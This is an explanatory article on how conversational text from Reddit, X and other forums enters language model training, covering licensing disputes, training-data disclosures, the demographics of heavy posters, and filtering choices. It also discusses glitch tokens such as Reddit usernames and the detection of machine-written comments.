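# How conversation from a single social platform shapes a language model

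## Where models get conversational text

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers train it on trillions of words that people wrote for other purposes, including news articles, encyclopedias, software code, books and conversations. Conversational data is text in which people talk to one another, such as comment threads and chat logs. Much of it comes from social platforms, and sometimes a single platform supplies most of it, even though that platform's text may be a small part of everything the model trains on. The platform's users then have an outsized chance to shape how the model converses, including its attitudes, phrasing, rudeness and politics.

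### From tokens to an assistant

Language models are trained on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, might divide "unfriendly" into "un", "friend" and "ly". *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes an open corpus of about three trillion tokens that the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, released for research on training data. The corpus includes 72 billion words from Reddit, a site of topic-based discussion boards. Those words make up 89 billion tokens, so a Reddit token averages about four fifths of a word.

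Pretraining is the first and largest stage. At each position in a text the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token the writer actually used becomes more probable. The quantity to reduce is the loss, the average of $-\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$ over all tokens $x_t$. Let $w_s$ be the mixture weight of a source $s$, meaning the share of training tokens that comes from it, and $L_s$ the average loss on that source's text. Then the total is

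$$L = \sum_s w_s L_s .$$

This formula has no term for truth or courtesy, so a model lowers its loss on a hostile thread by predicting hostile replies well. A source with a small weight adds little to the total loss, but it may contain nearly all the examples of how strangers reply to each other.

Pretraining yields a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and does not reliably answer questions. Continual pretraining gives an already trained model more next-token training on new text, such as a billion tokens of forum posts. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes fine-tuning on examples of suitable output and repeatedly having human reviewers grade several responses to the same prompt, with training that favours the better ones. These later stages add conversation from hired writers, users and other models,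 so an assistant's manner need not come from a platform at all.

### Stance, register, toxicity and political leaning

A text's stance is whether it is for, against or neutral towards a claim, a group or the person addressed. Under a news item about electric scooters, the comment "Good, ban them all" is against scooters, while "Which cities have banned them?" is neutral.

A register is a variety of language used in a particular kind of situation. For example, "Preheat the oven to 180 degrees" is in the register of instructions, while "lol just chuck it in at 180" gives the same advice in the register of a forum.

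Most research on language models measures toxicity as the probability, estimated by a classifier, that readers would find a comment rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to leave a discussion. For example, "You're an idiot, log off" scores high, while "I think you misread the chart" scores low. Soldaini and colleagues warn that toxicity has no single definition, that annotators' beliefs affect what they label toxic, and that existing detectors discriminate against minority groups. A toxicity score therefore reflects the judgment of the people who labelled the classifier's examples.

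Political leaning is a consistent pattern of stances across policy questions, which researchers usually summarise as left or right. A model whose answers support a higher minimum wage, stricter gun laws and wider access to abortion leans left by American standards.

### Why developers turned to Reddit, Twitter and forums

Most web pages have one author who addresses nobody in particular. People hold most of their conversations aloud or in private messages, where a web crawler (a program that downloads pages automatically) cannot reach them. Cleaning the downloaded text probably removes some of the conversation that a crawler does find. For Dolma's web pages, Soldaini and colleagues dropped paragraphs that did not end in punctuation, a rule that flagged 22.73 percent of the characters. They wanted to remove menus and other page clutter, but the rule would also remove a comment such as "same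 here lol".

Social platforms offered the missing conversational text in a convenient form. Each reply is linked to the post it answers, so software can rebuild the exchange, and votes roughly indicate which posts other users liked. As early as 2011, Alan Ritter, Colin Cherry and Bill Dolan trained a translation system on Twitter exchanges, treating each reply as a translation of the post before it. Forums and chat channels were also sources. The Pile, an open corpus that the volunteer group EleutherAI released in 2020, included Stack Exchange answers, Hacker News threads and logs from the support channels of the Ubuntu operating system.

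Reddit's first large role in language model training was to filter web pages. In 2019, Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI built WebText, the training corpus for GPT-2, from pages that Reddit users had linked to. They kept only links that had earned at least three karma, the points that come from other users' votes. After cleaning, the corpus contained about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. It did not include Reddit users' own comments.

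Chatbot builders wanted the comments themselves:

- DialoGPT (Microsoft, 2019) took GPT-2 and continued its training on 147 million exchanges from Reddit comment chains, about 1.8 billion words written between 2005 and 2017.
- Meena (Google, 2020) trained on 40 billion words, or 341 gigabytes, of public social-media conversations. Its developers did not name the platforms.
- BlenderBot (Facebook, 2020) did its pretraining on 1.5 billion Reddit comments. Its developers then fine-tuned it on far smaller sets of conversations that paid workers had written to display personality, knowledge and empathy.

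One platform dominated a whole stage of training for DialoGPT and BlenderBot. This became rare once general-purpose models replaced specialised chatbots, although conversation could still make up a large share of the training data. Half of the 780 billion training tokens for PaLM, Google's large 2022 model, came from social-media conversations in many languages, but Google did not name the platforms.

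### Who may train on which platform in 2026

Until 2023, developers could download Reddit comments in bulk for free. Reddit then began to charge for heavy use of its API, the interface through which programs fetch posts, and in 2024 it signed licensing agreements with Google and OpenAI. Both agreements permit training on Reddit posts, according to Particle.news' *Reddit Pushes Low-Capex AI Strategy After Q3 Beat*. The licences bring in little compared with advertising. EMARKETER's *Reddit posts 64% ad revenue jump, but Google dispute clouds outlook* puts Reddit's quarterly revenue in mid-2026 at $805 million, of which $762 million came from advertising. The remaining $43 million includes the licences and all other revenue. Investors were also worried then about a continuing dispute between Reddit and Google.

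Developers without a licence face lawsuits whose outcome is uncertain. Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court in 2025, alleging that Anthropic's bots had scraped its posts to train Claude. The five claims are breach of contract, unjust enrichment, trespass to chattels (here, interference with Reddit's servers), interference with Reddit's contracts with its users, and unfair competition. The absence of a copyright claim is understandable, since Reddit's users hold the copyright in their posts, as Masnick (2026) points out in *Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that it was in substance a copyright dispute. In March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson disagreed and sent it back to state court (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*). The order decides only where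 the case will be heard, but the distinction between the claims matters in practice because fair use, which has helped AI companies in cases about books, is a defence to a copyright claim and not to a contract claim.

Reddit is also suing Perplexity, an AI search company, and SerpApi, a firm that copies search results. According to MediaPost's *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi* (2026), Reddit alleges that they took Reddit posts from Google's results pages. Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal* describes the alleged purpose as training Perplexity's models. A federal judge in Manhattan let most of the suit proceed. If the allegation is right, a developer can get Reddit text without a licence and without crawling Reddit.

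X, formerly Twitter, reserves its posts for training AI models within its own corporate group. Since November 2024 its terms of service have given it a licence to train AI models on users' posts, and in June 2025 it barred outside developers from using its API or content to train large models. This benefits xAI, which develops the Grok models. xAI merged with X in 2025 and is now called SpaceXAI. Users can opt out through a setting that, as Dataconomy quotes it, covers both their posts and their exchanges with Grok.

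xAI was slow to confirm even the outline. In December 2025 Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, part of a university index of how open AI developers are, gave the company zero for naming its largest public data sources. In July 2026 xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) listed "social media posts" among the training text and mentioned X only in a promise not to train on the posts of users who had opted out. The revised version of August, SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), changed the phrase to "X social media posts". It covers Grok 4.6 as well, and it gives no share.

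Meta also trains its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts, as its privacy director told Australian legislators. GZERO Media's *Your Facebook and Instagram posts are now AI-training data* dates the Facebook material back to 2007. Meta began using Europeans' public posts and comments on 27 May 2025, unless the user objected. Private WhatsApp conversations were excluded, according to Fortune's *European users' public content and conversations will be used by Meta* (2025). Meta says on its transparency page that it uses public content from its products because this helps make the models "contextually aware" and keeps their behaviour in line with people's expectations. So Meta expects platform text to affect the models' behaviour as well as their knowledge, though it offers no measurement of the effect.

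### What the disclosures leave out

Two laws now require developers to publish information about their training data. One of them, California's AB 2013 (section 3111 of the California Civil Code), has required a "high-level summary" of the datasets since January 2026, but it does not specify how detailed the summary must be (Sokhansanj, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, 2026). The first filings, from OpenAI and Anthropic, gave no details of particular datasets (PYMNTS, *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute*, 2026), although the law firm Goodwin (2026) found Anthropic's more structured. xAI sued instead, arguing that the law exposes trade secrets and compels speech. A district court refused to suspend the law, and xAI's appeal was pending as of July 2026 (CAIDP, *Training Data Transparency (AB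 2013)*).

The European Union's AI Act goes further on paper. Developers of general-purpose models must fill in a standard template, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this includes a list of the top 10 percent of the domains they scraped. Such a list would show whether a social platform ranks high. The large developers have answered in categories:

- OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names one dataset, Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), and refers to "community and general-interest sites". Reddit does not appear, despite the licence.
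- Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), for the Gemini 3 Pro family, lists educational, government, legal and research websites. Reddit is missing here as well.
- Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for its model Muse Spark, names public Instagram and Facebook posts but refers readers to its developer pages for the domains.
- SpaceXAI names X as an example of a content-sharing service and describes the remaining domains by type.

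AIAL, a research group in Dublin, grades these documents. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* gives all four a C or C+ for transparency. The group could not find summaries for 46 other models that it believes need one. Enforcement began only on 2 August 2026, so fuller summaries may follow.

The amount of training text is no easier to establish. All four developers tick "more than 10 trillion tokens" for text, a band with no upper limit. Maynard notes in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* that a small open model with three billion parameters falls in the same band. Nobody outside the companies can work out from these documents what share of Grok's training text comes from X, what share of Muse Spark's comes from Facebook and Instagram, or how much Reddit text went into any model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Each platform's share of the conversational text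 is also unknown.

Open corpora are where actual figures exist. The composition of Dolma, with percentages worked out from the counts that Soldaini and colleagues published, is as follows:

| Source | Documents (millions) | Tokens (billions) | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (web pages) | 3,734 | 2,479 | 81.0% |
| GitHub (code) | 210 | 411 | 13.4% |
| Reddit (social media) | 377 | 89 | 2.9% |
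| Semantic Scholar (papers) | 38.8 | 70 | 2.3% |
| Project Gutenberg (books) | 0.056 | 6.0 | 0.2% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 6.2 | 4.3 | 0.1% |

Reddit is the only social platform that Soldaini and colleagues added to Dolma as a separate source, and they also compared ways of assembling its comments into documents. It supplies about twenty times as many tokens as Wikipedia and Wikibooks together, though it is far from dominating Dolma as a whole. Its share of the conversational text is probably high, but the exact figure is unknown because the Common Crawl pages must also include forum threads, which are not counted separately.

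A source's share of a corpus can differ from its mixture weight, because a developer can up-sample the source by feeding its files to the model several times. The Dolma count still gives a sense of scale for the closed models. Dolma's entire Reddit collection, used once, would make up 0.9 percent of a ten-trillion-token corpus. A larger corpus would lower that figure, and up-sampling or a fuller licensed archive would raise it.

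## Who writes on Reddit, X and forums

Even if every developer published each platform's share of its training text, outsiders would not know whose words the model had learned from. A platform's users are all the people who visit it, and its posters are the users who write something. Most users only read. Each poster counts in a training corpus in proportion to how many of their tokens the developer kept, so someone who wrote ten thousand comments matters far more than someone who wrote one. Surveys mostly describe users, without weighting them by how much of their text is in the corpus.

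### The people who use Reddit and X

The polling organisation Pew Research Center asks Americans every year which platforms they use. Its report *Americans' Use of Social Media in 2026* (2026) draws on a survey of 5,511 US adults between January and June. The figures below are the percentages of each group who say they ever use the platform.

| Group | Reddit | X |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 25 | 18 |
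| Ages 18–29 | 40 | 31 |
| Ages 30–49 | 35 | 20 |
| Ages 50–64 | 18 | 17 |
| Ages 65 and over | 6 | 7 |
| Men | 27 | 23 |
| Women | 23 | 14 |
| High school or less | 12 | 14 |
| Some college | 27 | 20 |
| College graduates | 36 | 22 |
| Republicans and leaners | 20 | 20 |
| Democrats and leaners | 32 | 19 |

Reddit's users tend to be young and well educated. College graduates are three times as likely to use it as people who never went to college, and adults under 30 are more than six times as likely as those over 65. Pew Research Center found that 36 percent of adults with household incomes of $100,000 or more use Reddit, compared with 16 percent of those with incomes below $30,000. Use of X varies less by education than use of Reddit does, but more by sex.

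Democrats' and Republicans' use of X has changed quickly. In 2023, 26 percent of Democrats and 20 percent of Republicans used it (both groups include independents who lean towards the party). *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (Gottfried and Park, 2025), based on Pew's survey of 5,022 adults, found that the order had reversed, with 24 percent of Republicans and 19 percent of Democrats using it. By 2026 the gap had almost closed, at 20 and 19 percent. The 2025 survey's margin of error was 2.8 points for each party's supporters, so that year's five-point gap is probably real, but the one-point gap in 2026 could easily be chance. Reddit use was steadier. In 2025, 26 percent of adults used it, including about four in ten college graduates, 28 percent of people with some college education and 15 percent of those with less.

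The overall level of use is less certain than these margins suggest. In the summer of 2025, Verasight's *Fewer than half of Americans use Reddit* put Reddit use at 45 percent of adults, 19 points above Pew's figure. Verasight recruits some of its respondents online, whereas Pew writes to a random sample of home addresses and accepts answers on paper. People recruited online probably use more websites, which may explain part of the difference. Comparing groups within one survey is safer than comparing results from different surveys.

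The skews are larger among people who regularly follow the news on a platform. Pew Research Center's *Demographic profiles of regular social media news consumers in the United States* (2025) reports that, as of August 2025, 67 percent of this group on Reddit were men, 85 percent were under 50, and 63 percent were Democrats or leaned Democratic, against 34 percent who were Republicans or leaned Republican. On X, 67 percent were also men, but 56 percent were Republicans or Republican leaners and 42 percent were Democrats or Democratic leaners. The 2026 figures for ordinary use imply that only about 54 percent of Reddit's adult users are men. A more engaged group can therefore look quite different from the whole user base, even before considering which users post.

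### A few people write most of the comments

According to the 90-9-1 rule, a rule of thumb for online communities, 90 percent of users only read, 9 percent contribute now and then, and 1 percent write most of the content. *Disproportionate Voices* (2025), a study of comments on news articles, cites the rule and finds that most commenters post only once or twice.

A small share of Reddit's users write most of its comments. In *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities*, Machado, Pacheco and colleagues (2025) counted the comments each account made in each month of 2021. About 10 million accounts commented in an average month. Around half of them wrote a single comment, while the most active fifth wrote 84 percent of the total. Reddit had claimed 430 million monthly users at the end of 2019, so perhaps one in forty users commented in a given month.

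Concentration increases with the size of a subreddit, as Reddit calls its topic boards. If $U$ accounts comment on a board in a month, the total number of comments $C$ is roughly

$$C = U + 0.33\,U^{1.27}.$$

The first term is one comment for each account, and the second is the rest. A board with 1,000 commenters would receive about 3,100 comments, an average of three each, while one with 100,000 would receive about 840,000, an average of eight each. The most active accounts write a disproportionate share of the increase. Machado and colleagues measured this inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone writes the same amount and approaches 1 if one account writes nearly everything. The coefficient rises with board size and levels off among the largest boards.

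People seem to behave differently on large boards. The researchers simulated boards of different sizes by drawing commenters at random from the real data, and the simulated boards did not reproduce the pattern, as they would have if large boards simply had more chances to attract a few compulsive commenters. A developer who collects text mainly from the most popular subreddits will probably depend more on heavy commenters than one who also samples small boards.

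Posting on Twitter was similarly lopsided before it became X. In *Sizing Up Twitter Users* (2019), Stefan Wojcik and Adam Hughes of Pew linked survey answers to respondents' accounts and found that, among American adult users, the most active tenth wrote 80 percent of the tweets. Women made up about two thirds of this tenth but only about half of the remaining users, a difference that a survey of who used Twitter would have missed. *Who Contributes to the Knowledge Sharing Economy?* (2015) tracked links to news sites on Twitter and found that a small minority of users shared articles and an even smaller minority were the first to post them.

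Specialist forums can be just as uneven. *Entanglement* (2022) examined a forum about internet marketing, where users wrote 30 comments on average but at least half wrote fewer than four. About 30 percent of users had posted ten or more times, and they averaged 92 comments each. By these figures, that group wrote roughly nine tenths of all the comments.

All of these studies count posts or comments, not tokens, so they don't measure how much training text each account supplies. Someone who answers questions in five paragraphs supplies far more text per comment than someone who writes "this". The studies also count accounts, and one person may have several.

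### How activity changes the political mix

The share of a corpus's tokens that comes from a group $g$ depends on four quantities:

$$\text{share}_g = \frac{n_g\, c_g\, \ell_g\, k_g}{\sum_h n_h\, c_h\, \ell_h\, k_h}$$

Here $n$ is the number of users in the group, $c$ the average number of comments each user writes, $\ell$ the average length of a comment in tokens, and $k$ the fraction of those tokens the developer keeps. The sum in the denominator runs over all groups. A demographic survey gives only $n$. A developer who discards short or unpopular comments will remove more of some groups' text than of others', so $k$ will differ between groups.

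Suppose that Reddit's text came only from its regular news consumers, who split 63 to 34 between Democrats and Republicans, and that the developer kept all of it. If everyone wrote the same amount, Democrats would supply 65 percent of the two groups' text. If Democrats wrote twice as much per person, their share would be 79 percent, because $126/(126+34) \approx 0.79$. If Republicans wrote twice as much instead, the Democratic share would be 48 percent. The doubling is hypothetical, but it shows that the same users could produce a heavily Democratic body of text or an almost evenly divided one.

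Something close to this happened on X. *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (Törnberg, 2025) uses the American National Election Studies, a large academic survey conducted around each presidential election. The survey asks people how they voted, which platforms they use and, for Facebook and Twitter/X, how often they visit and how often they post about politics. Törnberg first calculated the party balance of all users, then weighted each person by how often they visited, and finally by how often they posted.

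When users are weighted by how much they posted, Democratic voters led Republican voters by about 45 percentage points in 2020. By 2024 Republicans had a modest lead, a swing of about 50 points. When users are counted equally, the platform still leaned slightly Democratic in 2024. Many Democrats had kept visiting but posted far less, so a headcount would have missed most of the change in who was writing.

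The size of the swing is approximate because it relies on people's own reports of how often they posted about politics. Those reports reveal little about who writes the platform's jokes or football commentary. Törnberg also gave everyone who posted several times a day the same weight, whether they wrote 60 posts a month or 600, so the method cannot capture the influence of the heaviest posters. The survey had no equivalent question about posting on Reddit, where the Democratic lead among users was one of the largest of any platform in 2024, though smaller than in 2020.

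A corpus could contain equal amounts of Democratic and Republican text and still have very little from moderates. Törnberg compared people's ratings of the two parties on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). On both Facebook and X, people whose ratings were far apart posted about politics most often, and people who rated the parties about the same posted about it least.

### Programmers and users abroad

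American party labels describe only some of the people who post on these platforms. According to Reddit's 2024 stock-market filing, about half of its daily users were outside the United States. Twitter's share was larger. At the end of 2021 it reported 217 million daily users, of whom 38 million were American. Keeping only English text reduces the foreign share but does not eliminate it, since many people in Britain, India and Nigeria post in English. Their views on health care or guns may not match those of either American party.

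Specialist forums attract narrower groups. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed more than 80,000 developers in 2021. More than nine in ten respondents were men, and fewer than one in five lived in the United States. Respondents chose to take part and included people who read the site without answering questions, so the survey gives only a rough idea of who wrote the answers. It does suggest that a corpus with a lot of Stack Overflow text would have a higher share of male authors and a lower share of American authors than one would expect from the general American surveys.

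### A corpus belongs to its years

About 20 percent of American adults used Twitter in 2015 and 21 percent did in 2025, according to Pew, but the makeup of its users changed. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022. The swing in political posting appeared between surveys from 2020 and 2024, and the reversal in party use came between 2023 and 2025. A collection of tweets from 2015 therefore comes from a different public than one from 2025, even if a developer labels both "Twitter/X". The surveys do not show how much of the change the sale caused, since people were also moving between platforms for other reasons.

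Reddit has changed more gradually. The share of American adults who use it rose from 18 percent in 2021 to 26 percent in 2025, although a change in Pew's survey methods may explain some of the increase. Törnberg found that adults under 30 made up a smaller share of its users in 2024 than in 2020. The Reddit comments used to train DialoGPT end in 2017, before most of this growth in use. A corpus covering all of Reddit's history would contain more text from later years, because the volume of comments grew. Machado and colleagues chose to analyze 2021 partly because it had the most users and content of any year in an archive that began in December 2005.

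A survey can describe the people who wrote a corpus only if it covers the same period as the text. Pew's 2026 figures are a poor guide to who wrote a 2015 archive, and a model released in 2026 may have trained on both old and new posts.

### From a skewed group of authors to a model

A skew among the people who write on a platform does not by itself establish a skew in the model, partly because much of the text has little to do with the traits that surveys record. *Online Community and Connection in America* (Anderson, 2026) reports that nearly four in ten American adults belong to an online community and that these communities rarely focus on politics. A Democrat and a Republican who explain how to adjust a bicycle brake may write almost identical comments, in which case doubling the number of Democrats would not change what a model could learn about policy from those comments.

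A base model also adjusts its predictions to the text it has already seen. If the training text comes from several groups of authors, the probability of the next token can be written as

$$p(x_t \mid \text{context}) = \sum_g p(g \mid \text{context})\; p(x_t \mid \text{context}, g).$$

The first factor is the probability that the writer belongs to group $g$, given the text so far. The second is what a member of that group would write next. Suppose the context is a thread on a gun owners' forum about a proposed ban. The setting indicates who is likely to be writing, so the party balance of authors across the whole corpus has little effect on a model that has learned these patterns well. That balance matters more for a bare question such as "What do people think of the new gun law?", which gives less information about the writer.

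Other sources in the training data may shift the answer in a different direction, and post-training can change it again. To show that a skew among authors had affected a model, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models on text from different groups and compare the models' answers.

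## How platform text becomes a model's way of conversing

A platform's share of the conversational text in a corpus affects how a model answers messages more than its share of the whole corpus does. The conversational share depends on how much conversation the other sources contain and on what developers decide before training, such as which comments to keep and whether to store each reply with the post it answers.

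### Why a small source can set the default

One can treat a corpus as a mixture of sources. If source $k$ has mixture weight $w_k$ and yields a piece of text $x$ with probability $p_k(x)$, the whole corpus yields it with probability

$$p(x) = \sum_k w_k\, p_k(x).$$

Suppose a model has read a context $c$ that looks like part of a conversation, such as "My landlord won't fix the heating. What would you do?", and has to predict the next token $x_t$. Source $k$ yields this context followed by this token with probability $w_k\, p_k(c)\, p_k(x_t \mid c)$. Adding up the sources and dividing by the total probability of the context gives

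$$p(x_t \mid c) = \sum_k \frac{w_k\, p_k(c)}{\sum_j w_j\, p_j(c)}\; p_k(x_t \mid c).$$

The fraction is the weight of source $k$ in this context. It is higher than $w_k$ if such contexts are more common in the source than in the corpus as a whole.

For example, suppose a platform supplies 3 percent of the tokens and 90 percent of its text is conversational, while only 1 percent of the other text is. The platform's share of the conversational text is then

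$$\frac{0.03 \times 0.90}{0.03 \times 0.90 + 0.97 \times 0.01} = \frac{0.0270}{0.0367} \approx 0.74.$$

The result is very sensitive to the 1 percent figure, which is probably too low for web pages. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (*Organize the Web*, 2025) sorted a cleaned 200-billion-token sample of Common Crawl into 24 formats. They had a large language model label example pages and trained a small classifier on those labels. Comment sections and discussion forums made up 8.3 percent of the tokens, and question-and-answer forums another 0.8 percent. Replacing the 1 percent with the combined 9.1 percent lowers the platform's share of the conversation from 74 to 23 percent. That is still almost eight times its share of the corpus.

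The same figure allows a rough estimate for Dolma, where Reddit supplies 2.9 percent of the tokens and web pages supply 81 percent. If 9.1 percent of the web text and all of the Reddit text is conversational, Reddit accounts for about 28 percent of the conversation in those two sources. The true share could differ a good deal, because Dolma's web pages were cleaned differently and some of the crawled forum pages may come from Reddit.

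A trained model may or may not combine its sources this way. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) treats each training document as generated from a hidden "concept" and the prompt as evidence about which concept applies. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) uses a similar weighted sum over hidden tasks that a model associates with cues in the prompt. Both are simplified theories of what a model does.

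One of Dolma's experiments offers indirect support. Soldaini and colleagues trained small models on different mixtures of text. Reference material, mostly academic papers, made up 4.9 percent of one mixture and 24.2 percent of another, but the two models predicted unseen papers almost equally well. A model trained only on web pages did worse. The mixture formula would predict this, because academic prose is so easy to recognise that the papers' weight in such a context is close to 1 with either mixture. None of these mixtures included Reddit, so it is only an inference that conversation works the same way.

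The formula also assumes a separate predictor for each source. A real model uses the same parameters for every source, so training on Reddit replies also changes how it continues a customer-support chat or the dialogue in a novel. Many prompts don't closely resemble any single source. A request for a polite apology to a client is partly like a forum post and partly like a business letter, so the model has to generalise from both. Post-training can also override the default, so the calculation fits a base model better than an assistant.

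### Turning a comment tree into a document

A language model trains on text that runs in one direction, whereas a Reddit thread branches. Suppose someone submits a question about bicycle locks. Ana replies, Ben answers Ana, and Ana answers Ben. Separately, Chloe replies to the question. Soldaini and colleagues compared three ways of making documents from such a thread:

- Single comments: the submission and each comment become separate documents, which makes five here.
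- Partial threads: the submission stands alone, while Ana and Ben's exchange becomes one dialogue, up to a maximum depth of replies. Chloe's comment is a third document.
- Full threads: everything goes into one document, with indentation to show which comment answers which.

For each format, a model with 1.2 billion parameters was trained on up to 150 billion tokens and tested on eight sets of questions, mostly about science, reading comprehension and common sense. The model trained on single comments did best, and Dolma uses that format. The scores were published only as curves over the course of training, so there is no exact figure for the advantage.

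Their untested explanation is that the artificial formatting needed to join comments interferes with learning. They also suspect that joined threads add unhelpful text, such as short and repeated comments. If so, the experiment partly compared different comments, not just different arrangements of the same ones. The tests didn't measure conversation, and a format that helps a model answer physics questions could be worse for teaching it to reply to someone.

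Because Dolma stores Reddit comments singly, a model trained on it sees how Reddit users write but rarely sees a message followed by another person's answer, except where a comment quotes the one above it. In the mixture calculation, $p_k(c)$ is therefore close to zero for Dolma's Reddit text when the context $c$ contains such an exchange, however conversational the comments sound. The model probably learned most of its turn-taking elsewhere, for example from forum pages in the web crawl. My figure of 28 percent would then apply more to the style of the comments than to turn-taking.

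Other developers kept more of the exchange. For OPT, a model released in 2022, Meta kept only the longest chain of comments in each Reddit thread, which cut the Reddit data by 66 percent. In the bicycle example, this rule would keep Ana and Ben's exchange and drop Chloe's comment. It favours long exchanges, whether they are arguments or running jokes.

*Building a Swedish Open-Domain Conversational Language Model* (2021) describes a model trained on threads from Flashback, a Swedish forum. Its developers split each thread into records of at most 400 tokens, so the model often had to predict a message without seeing how the discussion began. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a corpus of openly licensed text, joins comments from the programming site GitHub into whole threads. The log it draws on doesn't record edits, so each comment appears as first posted, including any mistakes its author later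 corrected.

### Which comments survive

Before training, developers discard much of what a platform's users wrote. For Dolma, Soldaini and colleagues removed comments shorter than 500 characters, submissions shorter than 400 and anything longer than 40,000. Five hundred characters is about 100 words, far more than most people write in a chat message. The remaining Reddit documents average about 190 words, so training on them exposes a model to few of the platform's one-line replies.

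Comments also needed at least three more upvotes than downvotes. Soldaini and colleagues chose this filter because low scores are more common deep inside threads and on content that provokes emotional arguments. Both kinds of comment are part of how people converse on Reddit. The tenth reply between two people may have few other readers and therefore few votes. A vote threshold probably also removes more of the comments that go against a subreddit's majority view.

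Dolma also leaves out posts that their authors deleted or marked as "over 18", posts that moderators removed, and everything from 26,123 banned or sexually explicit subreddits. A toxicity filter removes more. Volunteer moderators therefore help decide what a model learns from, although an archive reflects only deletions made before it copied a post.

Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, reduces how often the platform's jokes appear in a model's training data. Reddit users paste the same blocks of text, known as copypasta, into many threads. A joke that appeared ten thousand times appears once in a deduplicated corpus. Dolma's method looks for exact copies, so it would keep a version with one changed word.

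### Filters modelled on pages that Reddit users liked

Reddit votes have also influenced which text developers take from other websites. For GPT-3, released in 2020, OpenAI filtered web pages with a classifier that scored how closely each page resembled "high-quality" examples, which included books, Wikipedia and WebText, the Reddit-linked pages used to train GPT-2.

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt this classifier. They trained it to distinguish reference text from unselected Common Crawl text, using 240 million words of each. A third of the reference text came from an open copy of WebText. That copy was mostly mainstream news, and 1 percent of its websites supplied 75 percent of its documents.

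They then scored 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, better educated and more urban areas tended to score higher. In a sample of 10,000 opinion pieces, using a first- or second-person pronoun such as "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 percentage points, after accounting for topic and length. Doubling an article's length raised the score by 9 points. People use those pronouns to address each other, and most comments are short, so the filter probably removed comment threads more readily than news reports, although the opinion pieces were not themselves conversations.

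Newer filters can move the balance in either direction. Wettig and colleagues measured two of them. FineWeb-Edu selects pages for their educational value. DCLM-fastText selects pages that resemble a reference set consisting mostly of conversations with GPT-4. According to the filter's developers, the rest of that set was popular posts from the subreddit r/explainlikeimfive, so Reddit votes still influence which pages the filter selects. The table repeats the earlier calculation for a platform that supplies 3 percent of the tokens and is 90 percent conversational.

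| Other text in the corpus | Conversational share of that text | Platform's share of all conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption in the first example | 1.0% | 74% |
| Common Crawl after basic cleaning | 9.1% | 23% |
| Common Crawl after FineWeb-Edu | 5.6% | 33% |
| Common Crawl after DCLM-fastText | 15.0% | 16% |

A developer can thus double or halve the platform's share of the conversation by changing only the web filter, without adding or removing any of the platform's comments.

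### Reddit usernames in GPT-2's vocabulary

GPT-2's vocabulary contains Reddit usernames. OpenAI built the tokenizer by starting with single bytes and repeatedly merging the neighbouring pair that occurred most often in a sample of text, until the vocabulary had 50,257 entries. A long string becomes a single token only if it was common in that sample. One such token is " SolidGoldMagikarp", the username of a member of r/counting, a subreddit where people count upwards together, one number per comment. The username appears next to every number they posted.

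A model learns what a token means from the places where it occurs in training. If developers build a tokenizer on one body of text and train the model on another, some tokens may hardly ever occur in the training text. *GlitchMiner* (2024) describes how these "glitch tokens" can cause repetitive, nonsensical or unrelated output. Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins, who drew attention to the phenomenon in early 2023, found that ChatGPT answered "distribute" when asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp".

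*Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) reports a systematic search for such tokens. A token counted as under-trained if the model never gave it a probability of 1 percent or more in prompts designed to elicit it. In a medium-sized GPT-2 model, 49 of 999 candidates were under-trained, including fragments of usernames. In GPT-J, which EleutherAI trained on different text with GPT-2's tokenizer, 200 of 999 were. " SolidGoldMagikarp" was under-trained in GPT-J and in Microsoft's Phi-2, which also uses that tokenizer, but the search did not confirm it in GPT-2.

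The usernames are strong evidence that the text used to build the tokenizer included some from Reddit. They don't show how much Reddit text a model was trained on, since GPT-J and Phi-2 got them by reusing the tokenizer.

### Comments that no person wrote

Software has long written some of Reddit's comments. AutoModerator, Reddit's own moderation program, posts the same notices under thousands of threads, and deduplication removes the exact copies. Language models can word every comment differently, so deduplication does not remove their comments.

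*Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) looked for machine-written text in 51 large subreddits between January 2022 and December 2024. The detector, Fast-DetectGPT, uses a small language model to compare the probability of a text with that of altered versions. Machine-written text shows a characteristic gap between the two. The study examined only comments of at least 250 tokens, about 9 million, and counted one as machine-written only if the detector gave at least a 99 percent probability that a machine wrote it.

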